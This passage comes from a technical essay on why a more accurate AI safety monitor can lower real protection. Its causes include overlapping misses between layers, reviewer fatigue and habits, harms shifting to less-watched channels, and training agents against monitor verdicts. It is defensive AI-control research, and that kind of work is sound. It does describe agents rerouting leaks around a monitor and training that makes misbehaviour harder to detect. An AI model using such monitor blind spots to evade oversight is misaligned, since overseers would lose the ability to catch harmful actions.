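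Depth equals a constant divided by disparity, so the same disparity error causes a much larger depth error for distant objects. With a constant of 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and underestimating that by one pixel makes the depth estimate 26 centimetres too large. At 50 metres the disparity is only eight pixels, and the same mistake makes the estimate about seven metres too large.

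The researchers trained the old upstream model to minimise errors in depth and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. They scored both on disparity, where the new model reduced the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. They then retrained two types of detector on each model's output and measured average precision, which combines precision and catch rate into a score out of 100:

| Detector | 3D score, old upstream model | 3D score, new upstream model | Bird's-eye score, old | Bird's-eye score, new |
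|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, P-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 50.34 | 49.30 |
| Cars, F-PTNET | 33.64 | 32.78 | 43.79 | 42.77 |
| Pedestrians, P-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 38.51 | 31.47 |
| Pedestrians, F-PTNET | 43.02 | 43.10 | 50.49 | 48.29 |

Seven of the eight scores fell. The results don't include margins of error, so the drops of about one point for cars could partly reflect variation between training runs, but the seven-point drops for pedestrians are harder to explain that way.

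Wu and colleagues attribute the losses for cars to upstream error. The new model's disparity error was lower than the old one's within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but higher beyond that (1.20 against about 1.11). Most cars are relatively far away, so the better upstream score reflected gains at distances where there are fewer cars.

That explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new model was better. But the detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, they scored higher with the new upstream model than with the old one, 34.20 to 30.53 for P-RCNN and 46.14 to 44.10 for F-PTNET.

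The repair improved on the original system by less than those gaps suggest. P-RCNN had already scored 34.42 with the old upstream model and the full training set, so replacing the upstream model and then changing the training data brought its 3D score back to roughly where it began. F-PTNET did improve, from 43.02 to 46.14.

### Two layers that miss the same harms

When two upstream models feed the same decision, the best version of one depends on what the other does. This can cause a loss that Wu and colleagues call upstream compatibility error. In one of their examples, the weaker model improves by becoming identical to the stronger one, but it then adds no information beyond what the stronger one provides.

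Layered monitors can fail in this way. In an invented example, a team runs two monitors on every action and stops the action if either one flags it. The first layer misses 20% of harms. The old second layer catches 60% of all harms and also 60% of those the first layer misses. A new second layer catches 75% of all harms, but only 30% of those the first layer misses. Out of 1,000 harmful actions:

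| | Old second layer | New second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by the second layer | 600 | 750 |
| Of the 800 that the first layer catches | 480 | 690 |
| Of the 200 that the first layer misses | 120 | 60 |
| Missed by both layers | 80 | 140 |

The upgrade raises the second layer's catch rate by 15 points, but it also increases the share of harms that get past both layers from 8% to 14%. The first layer was already catching nearly all of the additional harms the new monitor catches.

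If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of harms that each layer misses, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + Cov(miss₁, miss₂).

The covariance is zero when the layers' misses are unrelated, as with the old second layer, where both layers missed 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8% of harms. With the new layer, both would miss only 5% if their misses were unrelated, but the covariance adds nine percentage points. The new layer's 75% catch rate alone is a poor guide to the result because, depending on the overlap, both layers could miss anything from none of the harms to all 20% that the first layer misses.

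Misses are likely to overlap when a team builds both monitors on the same language model, trains them on the same examples or gives them the same input. They will also overlap if the team trains the second monitor on the first one's verdicts, because the second then learns to classify the harms the first one missed as harmless.

The new monitor does better than the old one if the second layer only confirms the first layer's flags, as in a cascade. The system then stops a harm only if both layers catch it, so it would stop 690 harms with the new monitor and 480 with the old one. The new monitor does better here because it catches more of the same harms as the other layer, which is also why it is worse as a backup.

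Developers can measure the overlap between the layers by scoring the second layer only on harms that the first misses, but even a benchmark large enough to measure overall accuracy may contain too few of these cases. With 100 labelled harms, the first layer would miss about 20. If the old second layer caught 12 of them and the new one caught six, the 95% intervals for their catch rates would overlap, at 39% to 78% and 15% to 52%.

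### When a reviewer's habits go out of date

People also adapt to a monitor. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor whose software predicts, with 95% accuracy, which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting the software on these patients and makes mistakes the old version would have avoided.

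Their measure of this risk, the compatibility score, is the share of cases the old model got right that its replacement also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both models get right) / (cases the old model gets right).

A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. To test whether compatibility matters, the researchers paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. The worker could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or could work out the answer for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time and always wrong about objects with a certain combination of features, such as blue squares. Workers could learn this pattern from the results.

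Halfway through 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. When the update only removed errors, workers earned more than they would have with no update. When it also introduced new errors, they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to relearn when to trust it. This is direct experimental evidence that raising an aid's accuracy can lower a team's performance.

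A worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts 80 answers in 100, all of them right, and earns $3.20. Suppose all of the new Marvin's errors fall on objects the worker used to trust. Out of habit, the worker still accepts the same 80 answers, but 15 are now wrong, and the worker earns 20 cents. After relearning, the worker accepts the 85 right answers and earns $3.40. That is only 20 cents more per 100 answers than with the old Marvin, so it might take 1,500 answers after relearning to recover the $3.00 lost on each 100 before it.

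In that worst case, each object judged by the old habit costs 3 cents, and each object after relearning gains 0.2 cents. A worker who took about five objects to adjust would need most of the remaining 75 to recover the loss. Over several thousand objects, the update would probably have produced a net gain. The experiment shows that an upgrade can do harm for a while, and how long depends on how quickly people notice the change.

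Ordinary training does little to stop a new model from making errors that the old one didn't. The researchers trained classifiers on 200 examples from records of court defendants, borrowers and hospital patients, then trained replacements on 5,000. AUROC rose in all six comparisons, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. In the worst case, a model that predicted deaths in hospital improved its AUROC from 0.68 to 0.77 but misclassified 60% of the patients its predecessor had classified correctly. Most real updates involve a smaller change in training data, so these scores may exaggerate the usual disruption.

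### Extra accuracy on cases people check anyway

Even when reviewers know a monitor well, a gain in accuracy may fall where it can't help them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model a person who either accepts a recommendation or solves the case unaided. A right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case takes effort worth λ. If the person is right with probability a, accepting is the better choice when the AI's confidence is at least

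a − λ/(1 + β).

That threshold is 75% for a person who never makes mistakes, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5. Below it, the person does the work whatever the AI recommends, so the AI's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the outcome.

An invented example applies this to a monitor that is sure about 600 of its verdicts and unsure about 400. The system acts on the sure verdicts, and people check the unsure ones and correct any mistakes:

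| | Old monitor | New monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Sure verdicts that are right | 99% | 96% |
| Unsure verdicts that are right | 50% | 70% |
| Overall accuracy | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Errors that remain after people check the unsure verdicts | 6 | 24 |

The new monitor is six points more accurate and leaves four times as many errors.

How often this happens with real models is less clear. Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected pay-off instead of accuracy, and simulated the human partner. On one artificial dataset, a linear model's accuracy fell from 86% to 69% while the average pay-off rose from 0.593 to 0.654. But when they tested two types of model on each of four real datasets, the actual pay-off fell in all eight comparisons. An exhaustive search over simplified versions of the same datasets found improvements of at most 0.007. The calculation proves that the most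 accurate model need not be the best partner, but the experiments give little reason to expect a large gain from choosing a less accurate one.

### Do people check less when the aid is better?

The simulated partner checks every doubtful case with the same care, but real people may pay less attention as an aid improves. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters worked either without AI or with one they knew to be about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% accurate.

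The following estimates cover the last 32 applications, after a period of practice:

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Almost 100% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

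The firmest result is that recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% version. The number of times they clicked to reveal more information hardly differed. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have made people more careful than usual, while the better one did not make them much less careful.

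The evidence that this care led to better decisions is weak. The one-point gap in right decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). On the scale that also counts confidence, the difference is borderline significant (p between 0.05 and 0.06). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a popular retelling in which recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with no AI, but in the published estimates they did slightly better.

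The experiment also doesn't make a strong case for choosing a worse aid. Recruiters with the 85%-accurate AI were right 74% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would have improved their results by about 11 points. They must have overturned more right recommendations than wrong ones. Dell'Acqua assumes in a mathematical model that effort always produces the right answer, but the unaided recruiters were right only 72% of the time. Reduced attention does more damage where careful checking works well, as it may for a reviewer reading an agent's commands but not for a recruiter guessing at someone's numeracy.

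### People reviewing AI agents

Researchers have now run experiments on people who oversee AI agents, but they haven't yet compared a better monitor with a worse one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Each piece of work had to pass a set of automatic checks before participants could hand it over, and the instructions said these checks covered only basic functions. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the checks missed.

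Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. More skilled programmers did better, but people with more experience of AI agents did not.

The study also included defects that made the checks fail visibly. When the next task contained a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people. The hidden defects also varied greatly in difficulty, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Averaged over all task orders, having seen a visible failure made no difference to how often participants fixed hidden defects.

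A monitor that raises no alarm is like a set of checks that all pass. If reviewers see fewer failures because the monitor is better, they may have little recent reason to look for the harms it still misses. The study makes this plausible but can't show how large the effect would be, because the quality of its checks never changed.

Asking people to approve actions one by one also has weaknesses. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Some were asked to approve each action, and some relied on an automated reviewer. Others wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each type of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

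People who wrote rules saw an average of 10.9 approval requests, compared with 18 for people asked to approve every action, yet the share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. The designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fewer requests. But it is a reason not to assume that reviewers will examine each case more closely if a more selective monitor sends them fewer.

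Over longer periods, the number of requests probably matters more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, and anchoring, in which seeing the AI's decision first makes them more likely to agree with it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core weakness of this kind of oversight.

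Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not make clear what the command would do to the files. The sample includes only reported problems, so it can't show how often tired reviewers make mistakes.

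*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how reviewer fatigue could affect oversight. The simulated reviewer judges every case correctly up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each further case, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 50, sending all 125 test actions to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 72% of actions let 22% through, because fewer harmless actions used up the reviewer's attention first.

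That result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers of AI agents. But the same curve shows how a better monitor could lead a reviewer to find fewer harms. Suppose monitor A sends 50 flags a day containing six harms, and monitor B sends 150 containing eight, spread evenly. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 flags a day finds all six of A's harms. With B, the average chance of recognising a harm drops to 57%, so the reviewer finds between four and five. This reviewer opens every flag, unlike one with the fixed review budget discussed earlier, so a log of completed reviews would show no problem.

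### What the remedies cost

The pedestrian detectors show that retraining the parts around a new monitor with the old procedure may not be enough. Someone has to find out what the downstream part can no longer learn, and may have to collect new data for it. In a large organisation, dozens of teams may use one monitor's scores, each with its own models and schedule.

Before building a better component, a team can estimate whether it would help. Nushi and colleagues paid people to correct the output of each component in an image-captioning system, fed the corrections back into the system and had others rate the final captions. Fixing the object detector improved results by 18%, fixing the language component by 3% and fixing the component that picks the final sentence by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the component that picks the sentence. A monitoring team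 could likewise replace a monitor's verdicts with correct ones on a few hundred cases and see how much the later stages improve, though it would need to label those cases carefully.

Developers can also train the replacement to preserve what the old monitor got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss L:

total loss = L + λ·D,

where D is the loss on only those cases that the old model classified correctly, and λ here sets how heavily new errors count. In their tests, a modest penalty improved compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but pushing compatibility close to 1 made the new model noticeably less accurate. Another version of the penalty trains the new model to imitate the old one, which also encourages it to copy the old one's mistakes.

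The compatibility score can be misleading when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an old monitor correctly judges 9,900 harmless actions and catches eight harmful ones. Its replacement judges the same harmless actions correctly but misses five of the eight harmful ones. The compatibility score is 9,903/9,908, or 99.95%, but on the harmful actions alone it is 3/8, or 37.5%. For a second layer, the most useful figure is compatibility on the harmful actions that the first layer misses.

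Reviewers who handle different kinds of cases may need different monitor updates. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, gave extra weight in training to the cases a particular user had met before. On records of students answering questions, this improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility for seven of the ten students and made it slightly worse for three. The method requires each user's history and, in effect, a separate model for each user. If a monitor were trained this way, two reviewers could receive different verdicts on the same action.

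Running the old monitor alongside the new one is simpler. In the layered example, adding the new monitor as a third layer would mean the system misses at most 8% of harms, because the old second layer would still catch everything it caught before. The team pays to run another monitor on every action, and any false alarms that only the new monitor raises add to the total.

Reviewers also need time to relearn, and they need to find out when they were wrong. Marvin's partners could learn where the new version failed because they saw the result after every object. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw how their work had performed after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in those tasks to 51% in the next three. Practice may explain some of that rise, and their confidence matched their results no better than before. To give its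 reviewers similar feedback, a company would have to investigate cases they had already approved, including many in which nothing had gone wrong.

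## When deploying a monitor changes what it has to detect

The harms can also change in response to a monitor. An agent that is repeatedly blocked may find another way to finish its task, and people who misuse a system try new requests when the old ones stop working. Training the agent on the monitor's verdicts changes its behavior too. Offline scores don't reflect these changes because the recorded cases were collected when a different monitor, or none, was running.

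### Harms that move

Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents leak private data 100 times a month, 80 times in emails (kind A) and 20 times in uploaded files (kind B). The old monitor catches half of each kind. A new one catches 95% of the email leaks but only 20% of the upload leaks, which gives it an offline catch rate of 80%. Once it is running, the agents find many of their emails blocked, and 60 of the leaks move to uploads:

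| | Email leaks caught | Upload leaks caught | Total caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 50 | 50 |
| New monitor, on recorded cases | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80 | 20 |
| New monitor, after 60 leaks move | 19 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 35 | 65 |

The new monitor scores 30 points higher offline and misses 15 more leaks a month. If s leaks move, it catches

0.95(80 − s) + 0.20(20 + s) = 80 − 0.75s,

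because each leak that moves goes from a 95% chance of detection to a 20% chance. The result equals the old monitor's 50 when s is 40, so the new monitor is better only if fewer than half of the email leaks move.

In general, the break-even shift is the number of extra harms caught offline divided by the gap between the new monitor's two catch rates. Here that is 30/0.75, or 40. A monitor that caught 70% of both kinds would score ten points lower offline than the new one, but it would still catch 70 leaks no matter how many moved.

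Leaks may also stop instead of moving. If 60 of the email leaks disappeared, 40 leaks would remain and the new monitor would miss 17 of them. Its catch rate would fall from 80% to 57.5%, although far fewer leaks would get through than before. The catch rate can therefore fall whether results improve or worsen, and only the number of missed harms distinguishes the two.

How many harms move to another channel depends on what causes them. An agent that emails data to the wrong client by mistake has no reason to switch to uploads when the email is blocked. But an agent that is trying to deliver the data somewhere may well switch, and so may a person who is using an agent to steal the data.

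### Stable and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of such feedback. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution. In this theory the distribution depends on the model. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, which for a monitor include the threshold. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that arises when that model is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a case z, meaning the penalty for its error, then its performative risk is

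PR(θ) = E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ)],

where E denotes the average over cases drawn from D(θ). The parameters appear twice because they affect both the errors and the cases. An offline test of a new monitor θ′ on cases recorded under the old monitor θ measures E_{z∼D(θ)}[ℓ(z; θ′)] instead, which leaves out the new monitor's effect on the cases.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the cases that arise while it is in use. A stable model can be far from optimal, as a variation on the leak example shows. Suppose the old monitor catches 60% of email leaks and 30% of upload leaks, while the new one catches 90% and 30%. As before, 60 leaks move to uploads when the new monitor is in use. Out of 100 leaks, the monitors would catch:

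| | Cases that arise under the old monitor | Cases that arise under the new monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 54 | 36 |
| New monitor | 78 | 42 |

If these are the only two choices, the new monitor is stable, because it beats the old one on the cases that arise when the new one is deployed. The old monitor is optimal, because it catches 54 leaks in use and the new one catches 42. The new monitor wins in both columns, so an offline test, which compares the monitors within one column, would favor it.

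In the original example, a test on fresh cases would have exposed the problem, since the old monitor would have caught 50 of the 100 new leaks and the new monitor only 35. In this variation, such a test would not expose it, because the new monitor is at least as good as the old one at catching each kind of leak. The new monitor still lets more leaks through because more of them are now the kind that is hard to catch.

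### When retraining settles down

Teams often respond to a change in their data by retraining. In the version that Perdomo and colleagues study, a team collects cases that arise under the current model θₜ and picks the model that would do best on them:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θₜ)}[ℓ(z; θ)].

A stable model is one that this step leaves unchanged. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if εβ/γ is below 1. The three symbols mean:

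| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ε | Sensitivity | How strongly the cases respond to the model. If the parameters change by a distance d, the distribution of cases changes by at most εd. |
| β | Smoothness | How fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the cases change. |
| γ | Strong convexity | The least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The larger γ is, the less the best model moves when the cases change. |

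The theory measures changes in the distribution by the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. In a simulated bank, for instance, applicants change each feature, such as their number of open credit lines, by ε times the weight the bank's model gives it.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. If it is 1 or more, the guarantee no longer holds, and Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which retraining never converges.

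The original leak example can behave like this. Suppose 80 of the 100 leaks always end up in whichever channel the current monitor covers less well. The team retrains on 20 email leaks and 80 upload leaks, and gets a monitor that catches 95% of upload leaks and 20% of email leaks. The leaks then move back to email, so it catches only 35 of them, and the next retraining produces the previous version again. Every retrained version scores 80% offline but catches 35% in use, while the old monitor would have kept catching 50%.

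Convergence doesn't guarantee a good model either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a case. Retraining therefore ends near the optimum if cases respond only weakly to the model, but it can end far away if they respond strongly.

Even an optimal model may not be what a team wants, because performative risk usually measures prediction error, not harm. One of the paper's examples is a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 0.70 + 0.2(f − 0.5), where f is the forecast and the numbers are illustrative. A forecast of 70% makes the true chance 74%. Retraining raises the forecast to 74%, then to 74.8%, and it settles at 75%, where it matches the true chance. The average squared error there is 0.1875. A forecast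 of 83.3% overstates the true chance, which is then 76.7%, but its error is lower, at 0.1833, because it pushes the coin further towards heads and so makes the result easier to predict. If heads stood for a data leak, the forecast with the lower error would cause more leaks.

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) gives a more realistic example from medicine. A hypothetical hospital treats everyone with end-stage cancer with radiotherapy. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better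 on fast-growing tumours than on slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients who benefited most.

The following figures are invented, and assume that half the patients have each kind of tumour:

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with a fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |
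| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model gives only two scores. In that case, van Amsterdam and colleagues show, AUROC is the average of the share of survivors for whom the model predicted the better outcome and the share of deaths for which it predicted the worse one. The first share rises from 60% to 75% and the second from 60% to 67%. AUROC therefore rises because a tenth of all patients, who would otherwise have lived, now die.

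Their main theorem covers a simple setting in which a single yes-or-no feature divides patients into two groups. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the group for which the model predicts a higher chance of the outcome, and the sizes of the groups stay the same. Under these conditions, some models harm patients even though their AUROC after deployment is as high as before or higher. Whether a model is one of them doesn't depend on how well it scored on past data.

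The treatment changes for only one of the two groups. AUROC therefore rises when that group's outcomes move away from the other group's, and falls when they move closer. Whether this is good or bad depends on which group changed:

| What the model predicts, and who then gets treatment | Treatment before | If AUROC rises, the model | If AUROC falls, the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harmed | Helped |
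| A good outcome; patients likely to do well | No one | Helped | Harmed |
| A bad outcome; patients at high risk | Everyone | Helped | Harmed |
| A bad outcome; patients at high risk | No one | Harmed | Helped |

The hospital is in the top row, and a team that adds a monitor to an agent that had none is in the bottom row. Suppose the team's monitor flags half of the runs, and that without it 40% of the flagged runs and 10% of the others would fail. Its AUROC on recorded runs is 0.70. If its interventions halve the failure rate of the flagged runs, AUROC falls to 0.60. If they instead raise that rate to 60%, as interruptions might when they break good runs, AUROC rises to 0.77. A team that judged the monitor by its AUROC in use would therefore drop it when it helped and keep it when it did damage.

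A successful intervention makes a correct flag look like a false alarm only if the label records how the run ended. Annotators can avoid this by labeling what the agent was about to do before the monitor stepped in.

Calibration is no more reliable as a sign of success. In the same example, the monitor correctly gives the flagged runs a 40% risk of failure, and its interventions reduce that risk to 20%. The 40% estimate is now too high because the interventions worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if deploying it changes no one's treatment or the changes do not affect outcomes.

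Retraining can then undo the benefit. If the team retrains on the new outcomes, the monitor's estimate for those runs falls to 20%. With a cutoff of 30%, it stops flagging them, their failure rate returns to 40%, and the next retraining starts the cycle again. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes both with and without treatment. Such models need data from randomised trials, or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

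In their simulations, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects. The theorem's conditions are still narrow. They exclude replacing one monitor with another, for example, because some runs already had interventions. The table is meant for looking back at models that hospitals introduced without a proper trial. AUROC can also fall for ordinary reasons, such as a change in the patient population.

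It is often hard to tell which explanation is right. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one outside test, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that poor results like these could arise partly because a model prevents the outcomes it predicts, but they give no evidence that this happened with Epic's model.

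### Accurate predictions in Wisconsin's schools

A prediction can also stay accurate because the response to it has little effect. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012, estimates how likely each pupil in grades 5 to 8 is to finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts about the pupil, the school and the district. School counsellors mainly use the estimates to decide which new ninth-graders need attention first.

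*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021. The system's predictions were good. Nearly 97% of students in the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 70% of those in the high-risk group and about 90% across the state.

To estimate the system's effect, they compared students whose scores fell just above or just below a cutoff between risk groups. These students are nearly alike, so a difference in graduation should come from the label and whatever help followed it. Being placed in the higher-risk group raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 12%, so the system may have helped a good deal or not at all. The effect was still uncertain when they limited the analysis to schools that actively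 used the system.

Randomised trials of similar systems were also disappointing. After a year, a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 students found slightly less chronic absence but no change in the other outcomes it measured, such as suspensions. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may lack the guidance and money to turn a risk score into effective help. They also question whether schools need individual scores at all. A model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as their size and budget, was slightly less accurate but picked out students who were just as suitable for extra help. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. Similarly, if most harmful actions by an AI involve a few powerful tools, restricting access to those tools might prevent as much harm as a better monitor would.

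The study supports the claim that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a benefit, but it doesn't show that more accurate predictions lowered graduation rates. If the help had been very effective, more of the high-risk group would have graduated and the system would have looked less accurate. Its clear separation of the groups therefore isn't a sign of success. Predictions can be useful when a strong response follows them. Liu and colleagues contrast Wisconsin with Georgia State University, where an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points in a six-year randomised trial.

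### Choosing a monitor when the map is unknown

One objection to the theory is that hardly anyone knows the distribution map, D(θ). Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and know of no dataset that records a real one. To collect such a dataset, researchers would have to deploy many models and record what happened after each deployment, which would be expensive and sometimes unethical. Most experiments instead take ordinary data and add an invented rule for how people respond.

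Records from a single deployed model are a poor basis for estimating the map. If a monitor always blocks a certain kind of action, its logs contain no record of what would have happened without the block. Fitting a simple mathematical map to the records also introduces error, because the data are limited and the true response may not have the assumed form. A team can check that a model is stable by retraining on the cases that arise under it, but to show that it is optimal, the team would need to know what cases would arise under every alternative.

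These difficulties limit what a team can compute, but they don't make the old offline score more trustworthy. Ignoring the map amounts to assuming that D(θ) is the same for every monitor. That may be reasonable for careless mistakes, but is much less reasonable for deliberate misuse.

Choosing between two monitors also requires much less than the whole map, because the choice depends only on the cases that arise under each one. In the leak example, the only unknown is how many leaks move. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe earlier work with the same structure, in which a model changes the proportions of two groups but leaves each group otherwise unchanged. Even without an estimate of the shift, a team can calculate the break-even value, here half of the email leaks, and ask whether that many could plausibly move.

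More recent work, such as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), makes no assumptions about the map. In that paper's setting, a team updates its model repeatedly as new cases arrive. The team's regret is its total loss minus the loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same cases. With a no-regret algorithm, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Farina and Perdomo prove that if the team picks at random among the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable to within the average regret, however the cases respond.

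This matters for monitors because thresholds tend to break the assumptions of the earlier theorem. A small change in a score can determine whether the monitor blocks an action, so the cases it has to detect may change abruptly. Farina and Perdomo give the cutoff in Wisconsin as a real example of such a jump, although the estimate there was also consistent with no jump. They also report that, once εβ/γ exceeds 1, finding a single stable model can be as hard as a class of problems with no known efficient method. Allowing mixtures of models avoids that difficulty.

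Mixing can help in the original leak example. Suppose the team checks each run with either the email specialist or the upload specialist, chosen at random. If leaks move towards the channel with the lower catch rate, adjusting the odds by gradient descent, a common no-regret algorithm, would lead the team to use each specialist about half the time. Each kind of leak would then have about a 57.5% chance of detection, compared with 50% for the old monitor and 35% for alternating between specialists. If the team could handle the false alarms from both specialists, it could check every run with both and catch at least 95% of each kind of leak.

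A no-regret algorithm does not help in the variation where the new monitor catches at least as many leaks of each kind. It would settle on the new monitor, which catches 42 leaks, while the old one caught 54. The theorem guarantees a stable choice, but not the best one, and in this example only the worse monitor is stable.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Gradient descent's guarantee requires a convex loss, which a large neural network doesn't have. For general convex losses, the bound on average regret shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Each round requires deploying a model and learning the true outcome of a new case, which the monitor's own interventions may hide. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for stable mixtures that need few deployments, because deploying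 a model often costs far more than collecting data.

The cases can also take a long time to settle. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic may adjust to new route recommendations within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn how a bank's model works. If an agent tries uploads as soon as a monitor blocks its email, a short trial will reveal the shift. People may need months to find and share ways around a monitor, and if the trial covers only 1% of traffic, they may have no reason to look until the company deploys the monitor everywhere.

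## When a monitor's verdicts train the model it watches

Developers can also use a monitor's verdicts to train the agent. Training then changes the agent so that the monitor flags less of what it does. This can happen because the agent misbehaves less or because its remaining misbehaviour is harder to detect. With such training, the distribution map, which describes how the cases depend on the monitor, becomes part of the design instead of a side effect.

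### How a verdict becomes a training signal

The direct route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model in training, called the policy, then writes new answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. A reward model is therefore a monitor whose score serves as a training target. It usually scores general quality, but developers can subtract a score for harm from the reward in the same way. Training maximises

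average reward − λ × (distance from the original policy),

where the second term, a penalty with weight λ, keeps the policy from changing too much.

Filtering training data with a monitor affects the model less directly. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recorded runs contain a harmful action, and the monitor catches 90 of them without any false alarms. A developer deletes those 90 and trains a model to imitate the rest. Only 10 of the remaining 910 runs are harmful (1.1%, compared with 10% before), but the monitor missed all 10. The new model will probably do less harm than one trained on all the runs, and the same monitor will probably catch a smaller share of that harm.

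### An accurate reward model that teaches slowly

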